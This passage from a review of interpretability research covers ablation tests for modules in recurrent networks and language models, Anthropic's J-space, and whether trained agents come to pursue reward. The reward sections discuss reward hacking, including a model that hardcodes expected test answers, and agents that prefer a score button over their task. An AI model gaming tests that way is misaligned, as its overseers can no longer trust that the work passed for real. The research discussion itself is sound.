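Saha and colleagues tested the method most fully on recurrent networks with 256 neurons. For each pair of tasks, they trained *Q* together with two simple output layers, one to perform task A from $\mathbf z_A$ and one to perform task B from $\mathbf z_B$. They then ran the original network on new trials. At every time step, they applied *Q*, set one block to zero, converted the result back into neural activity and let the network continue.

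Removing block A should lower accuracy on task A by a large amount, $s_A$, and on task B by a small amount, $c_A$. Removing block B should do the reverse, with a large drop $s_B$ on task B and a small drop $c_B$ on task A. The *double-dissociation index* combines the four changes:

$$\text{index} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big)$$

It subtracts the larger of the two side effects from the smaller of the two intended effects, so one very selective ablation cannot make up for a poor one.

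In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicating which to report. Their average accuracies were as follows.

| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. A perfect index is nominally 1, but these networks would still be right half the time by guessing, so the highest index they could reach without falling below chance is about 0.37.

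Only linear maps achieved this separation. Reordering and rotation both scored near zero at every block size tested. Removing the residual (bottom row of the table) reduced performance on both tasks by about 15 points. The networks therefore had some parts that both tasks needed, as well as separable parts for motion and colour.

The experiment gives another example of a quantity that can be read from a network but that the network does not depend on. For comparison, the researchers used regression to find the direction that best predicted the motion evidence. This direction explained 77% of the variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

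### Softplus and tanh networks

The main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two of those tasks, Anti and DM1. In Anti, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

They compared two activation functions, the nonlinear functions that neurons apply to their inputs. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, always gives a positive output, while tanh gives an output between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied much more during one task than during the other. Only 30% did in the tanh networks, which is why earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lack modules.

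| Kind of separation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for the best way to assign whole neurons raised the tanh networks' score only to 0.08. Ablating directions in these networks would therefore reveal a substantial double dissociation that ablating groups of neurons would miss. A network guessing at random would be right 20% of the time in these tasks, so the practical maximum score is near 0.8. Relative to that maximum, the tanh networks partially separated the two tasks.

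Dorrell and colleagues' theory may help explain the difference. In their analysis, giving each source its own neurons saves energy because activities cannot be negative. That restriction applies to softplus networks but not tanh networks, so functions should be less likely to line up with individual neurons in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In the softplus column, the search over linear maps scored 0.70 and the search over rotations scored 0.73. Every rotation is also a linear map, so a perfect search over linear maps would have scored at least 0.73. The index therefore depends on the search as well as the network, and a low score may only mean that the search missed a better division.

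High scores may also be inflated, because choosing the best of many attempts tends to raise a score. The linear scores match the maximum that Saha and colleagues report across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, and during each search they kept the version of *Q* that did best on an approximation of the index. But the same procedure gave at most 0.05 for two other pairs of tasks, so it does not split every pair it receives. One pair combined DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and the other combined it with a version in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. In both pairs, the two tasks share the comparison that DM1 requires.

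### When a search imposes the division it reports

Saha and colleagues told their search which two functions to separate, so a sceptic can ask whether it found a division in the network or created one. They took this worry seriously and ran two controls on the ten motion-and-colour networks:

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the real targets | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amount of stretching | 0.0009 |
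| Trained on shuffled targets | 0.010 |

The random maps usefully show that flexibility alone does not produce a double dissociation, and the shuffled targets show that optimising a map for meaningless labels does not either. But neither control is very hard to pass, because a random map has little chance of picking out the directions a task depends on, and shuffled targets contain nothing for the search to learn. Saha and colleagues report no test on untrained networks, the control that weakened some of Lepori and colleagues' findings.

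That control matters because linear modularity can be almost trivial to produce. In the coin game, suppose the policy head computes each of its four move scores as a weighted sum of the encoder's 256 numbers, and the value head computes its forecast the same way. Each of these five sums has a list of 256 weights. If no list is a weighted sum of the others, someone can build *Q* by using the five lists as its first five rows and filling in the rest. Setting the value coordinate to zero then deletes the forecast without changing any move score, and setting the four move coordinates to zero deletes the move scores without changing the forecast.

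This works even if the encoder and both heads have random weights. Random vectors of 256 numbers are nearly perpendicular, so *Q* would need very little skewing. A perfect linear double dissociation just before the outputs would therefore show only that the two heads compute different things, which their designers already knew.

Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks are a harder test. All 11 tasks use the same output neurons, so the search cannot simply copy the weights of separate heads. The ablation also has to work over a whole trial, and each altered state feeds into the next step, where it can disturb the spared task. The separation of Anti from DM1 is therefore much better evidence than a split in a final layer would be, although it was the only success among the three pairs they tried.

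Their evidence from vision models is weaker because it lacks the ablation. They trained *Q* to separate a picture's content from its artistic style, using photographs redrawn in many styles. They tested the result by *retrieval*, finding the pictures whose representations are closest to that of a given picture. In an image network called Swin-Base, a picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared its content 5 times as often as those in the style block. With reordering alone, both ratios were close to 1. They also used retrieval to test for grammar and meaning in language models.

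The appendices also include controls for the vision result. With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed near 1. The search also failed to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the digit's identity, as expected, because the content determines the identity. So the content and style blocks reflect real regularities in the representation. But retrieval only shows that a linear map can sort the information, not whether the network uses content and style separately. The researchers suggest testing this by removing the content block and seeing whether object recognition fails while texture judgements survive.

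Nobody in these studies searched for a division between value and action in a shared encoder, but their methods could be used to do so. A fair test on the coin game would intervene early in the encoder and measure both the character's moves and the accuracy of the network's value forecasts. It would also need a second network with two heads trained on top of a random, frozen encoder. If the search separated value from action equally well in both networks, the encoder's training would not explain the division.

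## Modules in language models that were not designed to have them

Researchers looking for modules in large language models have taken most of their candidate divisions from neuroscience. Brain-imaging studies describe a *language network*, a set of areas that respond to sentences but not to arithmetic, music or computer code. Other areas respond when people reason formally, think about other minds or predict how objects will behave. Some neuroscientists dispute this account of language, but it is specific enough to test in models that were not designed with such a division.

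### A brain-imaging test for neurons

Neuroscientists find a person's language network by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this comparison, called a *localiser*, to language models. They picked the neurons whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text, set that activity to zero, and found that the models did worse on language tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of extending this method to reasoning as mixed.

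Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the language result. A few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A localiser tends to pick these outliers, because even a small relative change in them is large in absolute terms. Rounding their values can ruin a model, so setting them to zero might damage its language whether or not they belong to a language network. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compares the effect of ablating localised neurons with that of ablating random ones, but this would not remove the problem, because a random sample contains few outliers.

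### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues searched for *circuits* instead. A circuit is the smallest set of connections between a model's parts that is enough for a task. To test one, the researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are". They replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is *faithful*. With *m* as the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ as the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ as the score with everything replaced, faithfulness is

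$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

If the three scores are 0.8, 0.575 and −0.7, then *F* is 1.275/1.5, or 0.85, the minimum that Hanna and colleagues required of every circuit.

One study tested five language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement or the plural of an invented word, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. If the models had a language network like the one in the brain, the circuits for the form tasks should have overlapped heavily. But the median overlap, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, was only 0.15 between two form tasks, compared with 0.11 between a form task and a use task.

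Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran one task's circuit on another task. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between form tasks and 0.14 between use tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between the two kinds. They think this measure deserves weight because it depends on how much each shared connection matters, whereas overlap counts all connections equally. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them also put the form tasks together. Still, a circuit for one form task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so the form tasks did not depend on one common unit.

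Each layer of a language model has *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes each token separately. The circuits did, however, all include every feed-forward part. No whole feed-forward part can therefore be specific to one of these tasks, but each contains thousands of neurons, and different neurons might serve different tasks.

### Attribution patching on one addition problem

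Han and colleagues searched among those neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Their 46 tasks cover four domains:

- language (8 tasks), such as choosing between a singular and a plural noun;
- formal reasoning (20), which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code;
- physical reasoning (9), such as whether a surface absorbs or reflects light;
- social reasoning (9), such as how somebody feels after winning or losing a competition.

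Each task consists of *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. One pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", with the answers 101 and 102.

The researchers could have used activation patching, giving one neuron at a time its activity from the second problem. But the models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, and each would need its own run for every pair. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

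1. Run the model on "86 + 15 =" and record every neuron's activity just before the answer.
2. Do the same for "86 + 16 =".
3. Calculate the gradient for each neuron, which is how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 would change per unit of that neuron's activity.
4. Multiply the difference between the neuron's two activities by its gradient.
5. Add up the results over all the pairs in the task, and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals.

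For neuron *i*, with activity $z_i$ and a preference *L* for the right answer, step 4 is

$$\text{score}_i = \big(z_i^{86+15} - z_i^{86+16}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for 101 by 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so patching it should lower that preference by about 0.6. This is an estimate because it assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activity.

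The subtraction also means that the method finds neurons that carry the difference between two answers and misses neurons that do the same thing for both. For example, a neuron that registers that the problem is an addition would be equally active on both prompts, so it would score zero even if the model could not add without it. If different domains share neurons of this kind, they will look more separate than they are.

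### Overlap and ablation across four domains

The sets of top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, each set has 1,311 neurons, so these figures correspond to about 300 shared neurons within a domain and 76 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share one or two. The domains are therefore clearly distinguishable but far from fully separate. All six models showed this pattern, and a clustering program given only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

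Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons for one task matter for another. For example, they might ask the model to solve 19*u* + 14 = 413, whose answer is 21, while giving the top neurons for two-number addition the activity those neurons would have had on 19*u* + 14 = 337, whose answer is 17. If the equation task relies on the addition neurons, the model should become less accurate. They ran this test on all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks.

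Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Own neurons ablated, own tasks | Own neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
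| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most selective domain by a wide margin. For social reasoning, the same-domain loss does not differ significantly from either cross-domain loss (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The overall average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains were weighted equally, the average would be 19.1.

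The type of ablation matters even more. Giving a neuron the activity from the alternative problem both removes information and pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activity.

| Domain | Loss with activity from the other problem | Loss with average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 |
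| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 |

When the physical reasoning neurons were set to their average activity, losses in other domains were at most 0.6 points, so the effect was still selective. But the model could still solve nearly all the physical problems without any useful signal from these neurons. They influence the answer when they carry a misleading signal, but other neurons can largely replace them, so they only partly qualify as a functional unit.

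Selectivity also falls as the sets of ablated neurons grow. When the researchers ablated the top 5% of neurons in the same model instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. The specialised neurons seem to be a small group at the top of the ranking, above many others that contribute to several domains.

### Did the tasks create the domains?

Tasks in the same domain use similar wording, so the method might group them even in a model that could not solve them. Han and colleagues checked this with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. It could do the language tasks but usually chose the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did little to separate the three kinds of reasoning.

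This is good evidence that the prompts alone do not produce the result, but weaker evidence that the separation comes from the ability to reason, because GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the main models. Attribution patching has little to measure when a model barely reacts to the difference between two prompts.

In a second check, the researchers tested whether similar prompts could explain the neuron overlap. They grouped the tasks by text similarity and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while grouping by the best of four measures of text similarity scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for text similarity. The effect was much smaller with the measure based on the meaning of whole sentences than with the other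 three, so similar meaning explains some of the overlap but not all of it.

Neither check tests whether tasks share neurons because their answers are similar. All nine arithmetic tasks end in numbers, and the three emotion tasks end in names of feelings, so some shared neurons may help produce a type of word instead of a type of reasoning. Similar answers cannot easily explain why arithmetic shares neurons with code, since several code tasks end in ordinary words such as "apple". The problem is more serious for language, where five of the eight tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so the "language" neurons may largely be neurons for grammatical number. The main finding of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), stated in its title, fits this narrower reading.

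Han and colleagues suggest that the domains separate because mixed neurons would interfere with each other, both when a model handles several kinds of reasoning at once and when training on one kind disturbs another. They argue that saving energy cannot be necessary for this separation, since training does not penalise a model for using many neurons. But in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, larger weights also use more energy, and many training methods favour small weights. The experiments do not test either explanation.

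### Why the studies can all be right

In Hanna and colleagues' study, tasks that test the form of language overlapped with each other only slightly more than with other tasks. Han and colleagues' language tasks overlapped with each other by only 9.9%, but with tasks from other domains by just 1.0%. The studies differ mainly in how sharply language stands out from other tasks. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, because only two of Hanna and colleagues' five form tasks depend on singular and plural. Hanna and colleagues also required each circuit to recover 85% of the model's performance, which brings in many weakly involved parts. Han and colleagues kept a fixed 0.1% of neurons, and their contrast between domains shrank when they kept more.

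The result can also be consistent with the ablations of Command A+, the mixture of experts in which only the Arabic family of experts clearly passed as a module. A family of 16 experts is an eighth of the 128, more than a hundred times the share of the model that Han and colleagues ablated. Routing also determined which experts made up a family, whereas Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Neurons for arithmetic could be highly selective and still be spread over dozens of experts, each of which also contains neurons for other tasks. Ablating any family of experts would then damage several subjects.

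The two studies also use different criteria. The Command A+ study rejected a family if the worst damage to any other subject exceeded a third of the damage to its own. Han and colleagues report average damage, which can hide one badly affected domain. Disabling their physical reasoning neurons lowered scores on the 37 tasks outside the domain by 4.1 points on average. In an invented example consistent with that average, the nine social tasks lose 10 points each and the other 28 lose 2.2. Physical reasoning would then fail the stricter rule, because 10 points is more than a third of the 16.0 lost on its own tasks.

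None of Han and colleagues' six models has experts, so nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same network. To see whether the two results fit together, researchers could choose neurons by attribution in Command A+ and check how they are distributed among its experts.

### Language and reasoning are not perception and action

None of the four domains corresponds to perception, reward or action. In every task, the model receives text and predicts the next word. The physical reasoning tasks test for knowledge that charcoal absorbs light, for example, not for the ability to recognise charcoal in a picture. No task offers a reward or requires the model to act to obtain one. The study therefore provides evidence that training can create specialised groups of neurons, but it did not test whether training creates groups for perception, reward or action.

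The top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and late layers, but only language neurons are also common in the early ones. This difference is the closest thing to an input stage, and Han and colleagues take it as a sign that the model first parses the text and then reasons about the result.

The placement of the changed words may also contribute. The researchers measured activity only at the last token before the answer. In the published examples of three language tasks, the changed word is that token, as in "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those", so even the earliest neurons can respond to the difference. Both addition prompts end with an equals sign, so neurons there can respond to the difference between 15 and 16 only after attention heads have copied it from an earlier token. Moving the changed word further from the answer in the language tasks would show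 how much of the early activity remains.

The method could test the three-part division with different minimal pairs. In a text version of the coin game, one set of pairs could change what is to the character's left, another could change how many points a coin is worth, and a third could change which command moves the character left. If perception, value and action depend on separate neurons, ablating the neurons for one kind of change should leave the model's response to the other two mostly intact.

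### A unit that nobody had drawn

The search so far has started from divisions that people already had in mind. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a different kind of candidate module in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from one property, whether a representation is ready for the model to put into words, and then tested what else such representations do.

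Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. Adding activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later in the text. To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change in the representation *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* affects the final layer at the same or a later position *t′*, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

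$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

Combining this matrix with the model's output weights gives the directions. Typically about 25 of them are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the set of representations that such small combinations can form. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The directions together can span the whole representation, and different ones are active at different times, so the J-space is not a subspace in the usual sense.

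One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This shows that the J-space can affect reasoning, but the rest of the representation might do so equally well. To test this, the researchers identified the representation of the unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over many prompts that imply the same thing. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which held only 10 to 15% of its variation, and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

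| Part swapped | Prompts on which the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 6% |

The last row matters most because it shows that the remainder has most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers. Intervening on both parts comes close to showing that one part of the network does a job that the rest does not. No diagram of a language model includes a component for this job. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), nobody designed the J-space, and it is present before the training that turns a model into an assistant.

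Other tests show that some tasks do not need the J-space. When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named a French author but still continued the passage in Spanish, so information about the language affects these two tasks by different routes. In a broader test, removing the ten most active directions at each position across many layers lowered accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice and sentiment tests. This is a single dissociation, and two-step questions may just be easier to disrupt. Gurnee and colleagues do not report an ablation that spares two-step reasoning and destroys sentiment classification.

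Gurnee and colleagues call the first third of the layers "sensory", the middle "workspace" and the last few "motor". These names resemble sense-plan-act but are weak evidence for it, because any network that receives words at one end and produces them at the other must have early layers closer to the input and late layers closer to the output. The boundary between the first two bands has some independent support. When the researchers blended two country names in the input, the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while later layers switched sharply from one country to the other. The researchers say they found no clearly separable input processors and have not shown that the activity outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules.

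One example comes closer to value and action. The model had to choose between A and B after being told that its last choice of A had made it either happy or sad. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the J-space after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice. The plan for the next action was therefore in the same J-space that held the spider in the other example. Because the swap changed only the plan, it cannot show whether the model's assessment of the outcome has a unit of its own.

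## Looking for reward and goals inside trained systems

Researchers use the word "reward" for at least four different things, so anyone looking for a unit that assesses outcomes has to decide what it would contain.

### Four things called reward

Suppose someone adds a button to the coin game after training. Stepping on it raises the score by 10 points, even though the character collects no coins.

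| Meaning of "reward" | Example in the coin game | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | the +1 that the game program issues for a coin | read the training code |
| Estimate of future success | a forecast of 3 when three coins are within reach | compare forecasts with later scores, then intervene |
| Representation of a goal | activity that makes the character head for one square and not another | edit the activity and see where the character goes |
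| Drive to obtain reward | choosing the button over the coins | offer points and coins separately |

A network can have any of these without the others. It can estimate success without using that estimate to choose its actions, just as a spectator can tell who is winning a chess game without caring about the result. A character that walks to every coin and ignores the button is pursuing coins, even though the training program used points to produce that behaviour.

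Theories of human motivation face a similar ambiguity. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to correspond to an innate signal that drives learning, and it should also be what the person is trying to achieve, but one thing may not be able to meet both demands.

### Does training on reward produce a system that pursues it?

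The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it generally does not. His essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In the simplest of these, the training program changes the weights θ after an action *a* in state *s* by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, *R* is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. In this formula, reward only scales the change. It is not an input to the network, and the network doesn't have to represent it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something an agent would want.

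One of his examples is an agent whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are the ones that recognise trash and move the arm. If the agent later works out that the button causes these training updates, it has no trained tendency to seek them. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of clearing up trash.

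Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can get only one of the two. In the coin game, such an agent would choose the button. The definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without containing an explicit representation of reward.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that primarily aim at it. Some learning methods have been proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

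The argument about red objects also works against Turner's conclusion. If training favours all these aims equally, it gives no reason to expect an agent to pursue trash rather than reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward should be taken seriously as a candidate because it is a simple goal, and an agent that pursues it directly needs no extra reasoning about how a high score would serve some other purpose.

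Varied training may make an agent more likely to pursue reward. An agent trained on mazes, sonnets and computer code earns reward in all three, while a habit of finding exits helps only in the mazes. Turner acknowledges this possibility but notes that such training also favours simply doing each rewarded activity. He had not analysed agents that start as language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Their thoughts about reward could therefore be active early enough for training to strengthen them. A policy-gradient method might also produce a network that learns and plans from rewards as it runs. Such a network could pursue reward even though the method that trained it does no planning.

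Behaviour during training is unlikely to settle the dispute. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) observes that a drive for reward, a collection of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research uses "motivation" there as a model of an AI's inputs and outputs, without claiming that it corresponds to any internal mechanism. Even a model that cheats on a software test by writing the expected answers directly into its code may be pursuing reward, trying to pass the test or repeating a habit that worked before.

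### A maze network with two destinations

Experiments can help by separating things that always occurred together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained networks to reach a piece of cheese placed somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares of a maze, then put the cheese elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, and in others it passed the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

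Mini and colleagues used 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two destinations separated at some square. Predicting that the network would always reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. Walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to route length, so the network seems more likely to pursue cheese that looks close.

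This fits Turner's point that training can strengthen anything that accompanies reward. It fits poorly with a diagram in which perception supplies the facts and a separate component selects what to pursue, since how near the cheese appears affects which destination the network selects. The experiment doesn't test for a drive to obtain reward, because the mazes contained nothing like the coin game's button.

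### Redirecting the network with one number

About halfway through the network, its representation consists of 128 grids, called *channels*, each 16 squares by 16. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 in which positive activity marked the cheese's position.

They tested these channels with a form of activation patching. While the network processed one maze, they replaced the 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze, and checked whether the most likely move changed at the square where the routes separate. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information that affects it.

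In a more striking test, the researchers changed just one of 32,768 activations. They set it, in channel 55, to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze while ignoring the real cheese. This did not always work, and squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner were harder to target.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each move on the direct path to a target and calculated the geometric mean. If a path has four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the result is

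$$(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4)^{1/4} \approx 0.73$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These figures are less impressive than they look. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole path about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%.

Moving the actual cheese redirected the network better than either edit did, so the network must also respond to the cheese through mechanisms the researchers had not found. They describe its goal representations as redundant and distributed.

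The edit may not have changed a goal at all. A thirsty traveller who sees a mirage changes direction but still wants water. Similarly, the edited network may still have tended to seek cheese, but represented the cheese in the wrong place. To change the goal in a stronger sense, an edit would have to make the network head for, say, dead ends while it still represented the cheese correctly. On this reading, the 11 channels are closer to perception than to value, and the tendency to move towards the position they mark is produced elsewhere in the network, perhaps across all the later layers.

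### Plans on the board

Later studies of game-playing networks looked for plans instead of destinations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual search procedure. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Patching showed that activity on the squares involved in later moves had an unusually large influence on the network's current move.

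In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. The agent had recurrent layers but no built-in planning component. The researchers trained probes to read from the agent's activations the direction in which it would next push a box off each square. When they added the vectors the probes had learned to those activations, the agent formed and followed different plans.

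These interventions are better evidence than decoding alone that the networks use the information the probes found. But both networks store information about future moves square by square, in layers that also represent the current board, so a search for a separate planning region would fail. A search for separate activation directions at each square might still find a functional division between the plan and the current board. The studies also don't explain why one plan is better than another, which is what a value component would assess.

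### A probe for expected success in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, make the most direct claim to have found reward inside a trained system. They report two small groups of neurons in language models. "Value neurons" predict whether the model will answer correctly, and "dopamine neurons" track how its chance of doing so changes as it works.

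A *neuron* in their study is one coordinate of the hidden state, not one of the feed-forward neurons that Han and colleagues ablated. The difference matters because all later layers receive the hidden state, so changing one coordinate can affect many computations at once. Xu and colleagues ran most of their ablations on a version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights, whose hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, so one percent of them is about 36.

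Their value probe is a small network that converts the hidden state at one layer into a forecast *V*. The reward *r* is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They trained the probe to make the temporal-difference errors small, rather than fitting each forecast directly to *r*. Because there is almost no discounting and no reward before the end, each error except the last is roughly the change from one forecast to the next. The last error is *r* minus the final forecast.

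Suppose the forecasts on a three-token answer are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, and the answer is wrong, which counts as 0. Subtracting each forecast from the value that follows it gives errors of 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, and the sum of their squares is 0.26. Training lowers this sum over many answers, so each forecast moves towards the next one and the last moves towards the actual result.

The researchers then tested how few coordinates the probe needs. They removed the coordinates on which the probe's weights had the smallest total size, and measured how well the forecast made before the first word of the answer still predicted success. They used the *AUC*, the chance that a question the model goes on to answer correctly has a higher forecast than one it gets wrong; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC hardly fell even when fewer than 1% of the coordinates remained. They found the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and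 Phi models, and on tests that included mathematics, science questions, programming and following instructions.

Finding such information is not surprising. The soft-optimal identity links a policy to values, although Xu and colleagues cite it as a motivation, not a proof, and Garcin and colleagues had already found value information in actors that nobody trained to predict value. The new claim is that a few coordinates hold this information. Xu and colleagues point out that a single number, the probability of success, can summarise everything relevant to predicting success. But that number could be encoded along a direction that involves all 3,584 coordinates, so the argument does not show that only a few carry it.

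The pruning test shows that a few coordinates are enough for the probe, but the others may also contain the information. Someone could check by removing the top 1% of coordinates and training a new probe on the rest. If the new probe did equally well, information about expected success would be present throughout the hidden state.

### What does the probe read from a question?

Before the answer begins, the hidden state can only reflect the question, so a probe can do fairly well by learning which questions are hard for the model. Xu and colleagues compared their forecasts with several simpler predictors, including the length of the question. Across four models and two tests, the value neurons averaged an AUC of 0.67, and question length averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length alone did better than the value neurons on both tests, by 0.77 to 0.71 in mathematics and 0.65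 to 0.63 in science. The comparison slightly favours the value neurons, because the researchers report their results at the best pruning level.

Such cues produced a misleading result in recent research on reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that seemed to identify a model's mode of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the influence of question format.

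The value probe does better at the end of an answer, where its AUC is mostly above 0.8 on another set of mathematics problems. By then the hidden state can reflect the solution as well as the question. Comparing many answers to the same question would be a cleaner test, because it would hold the question's difficulty and length constant.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model needs these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and ran the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The intact model scored 75.2%. For comparison, they also removed random coordinates and coordinates chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activity.

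| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Wanda's choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
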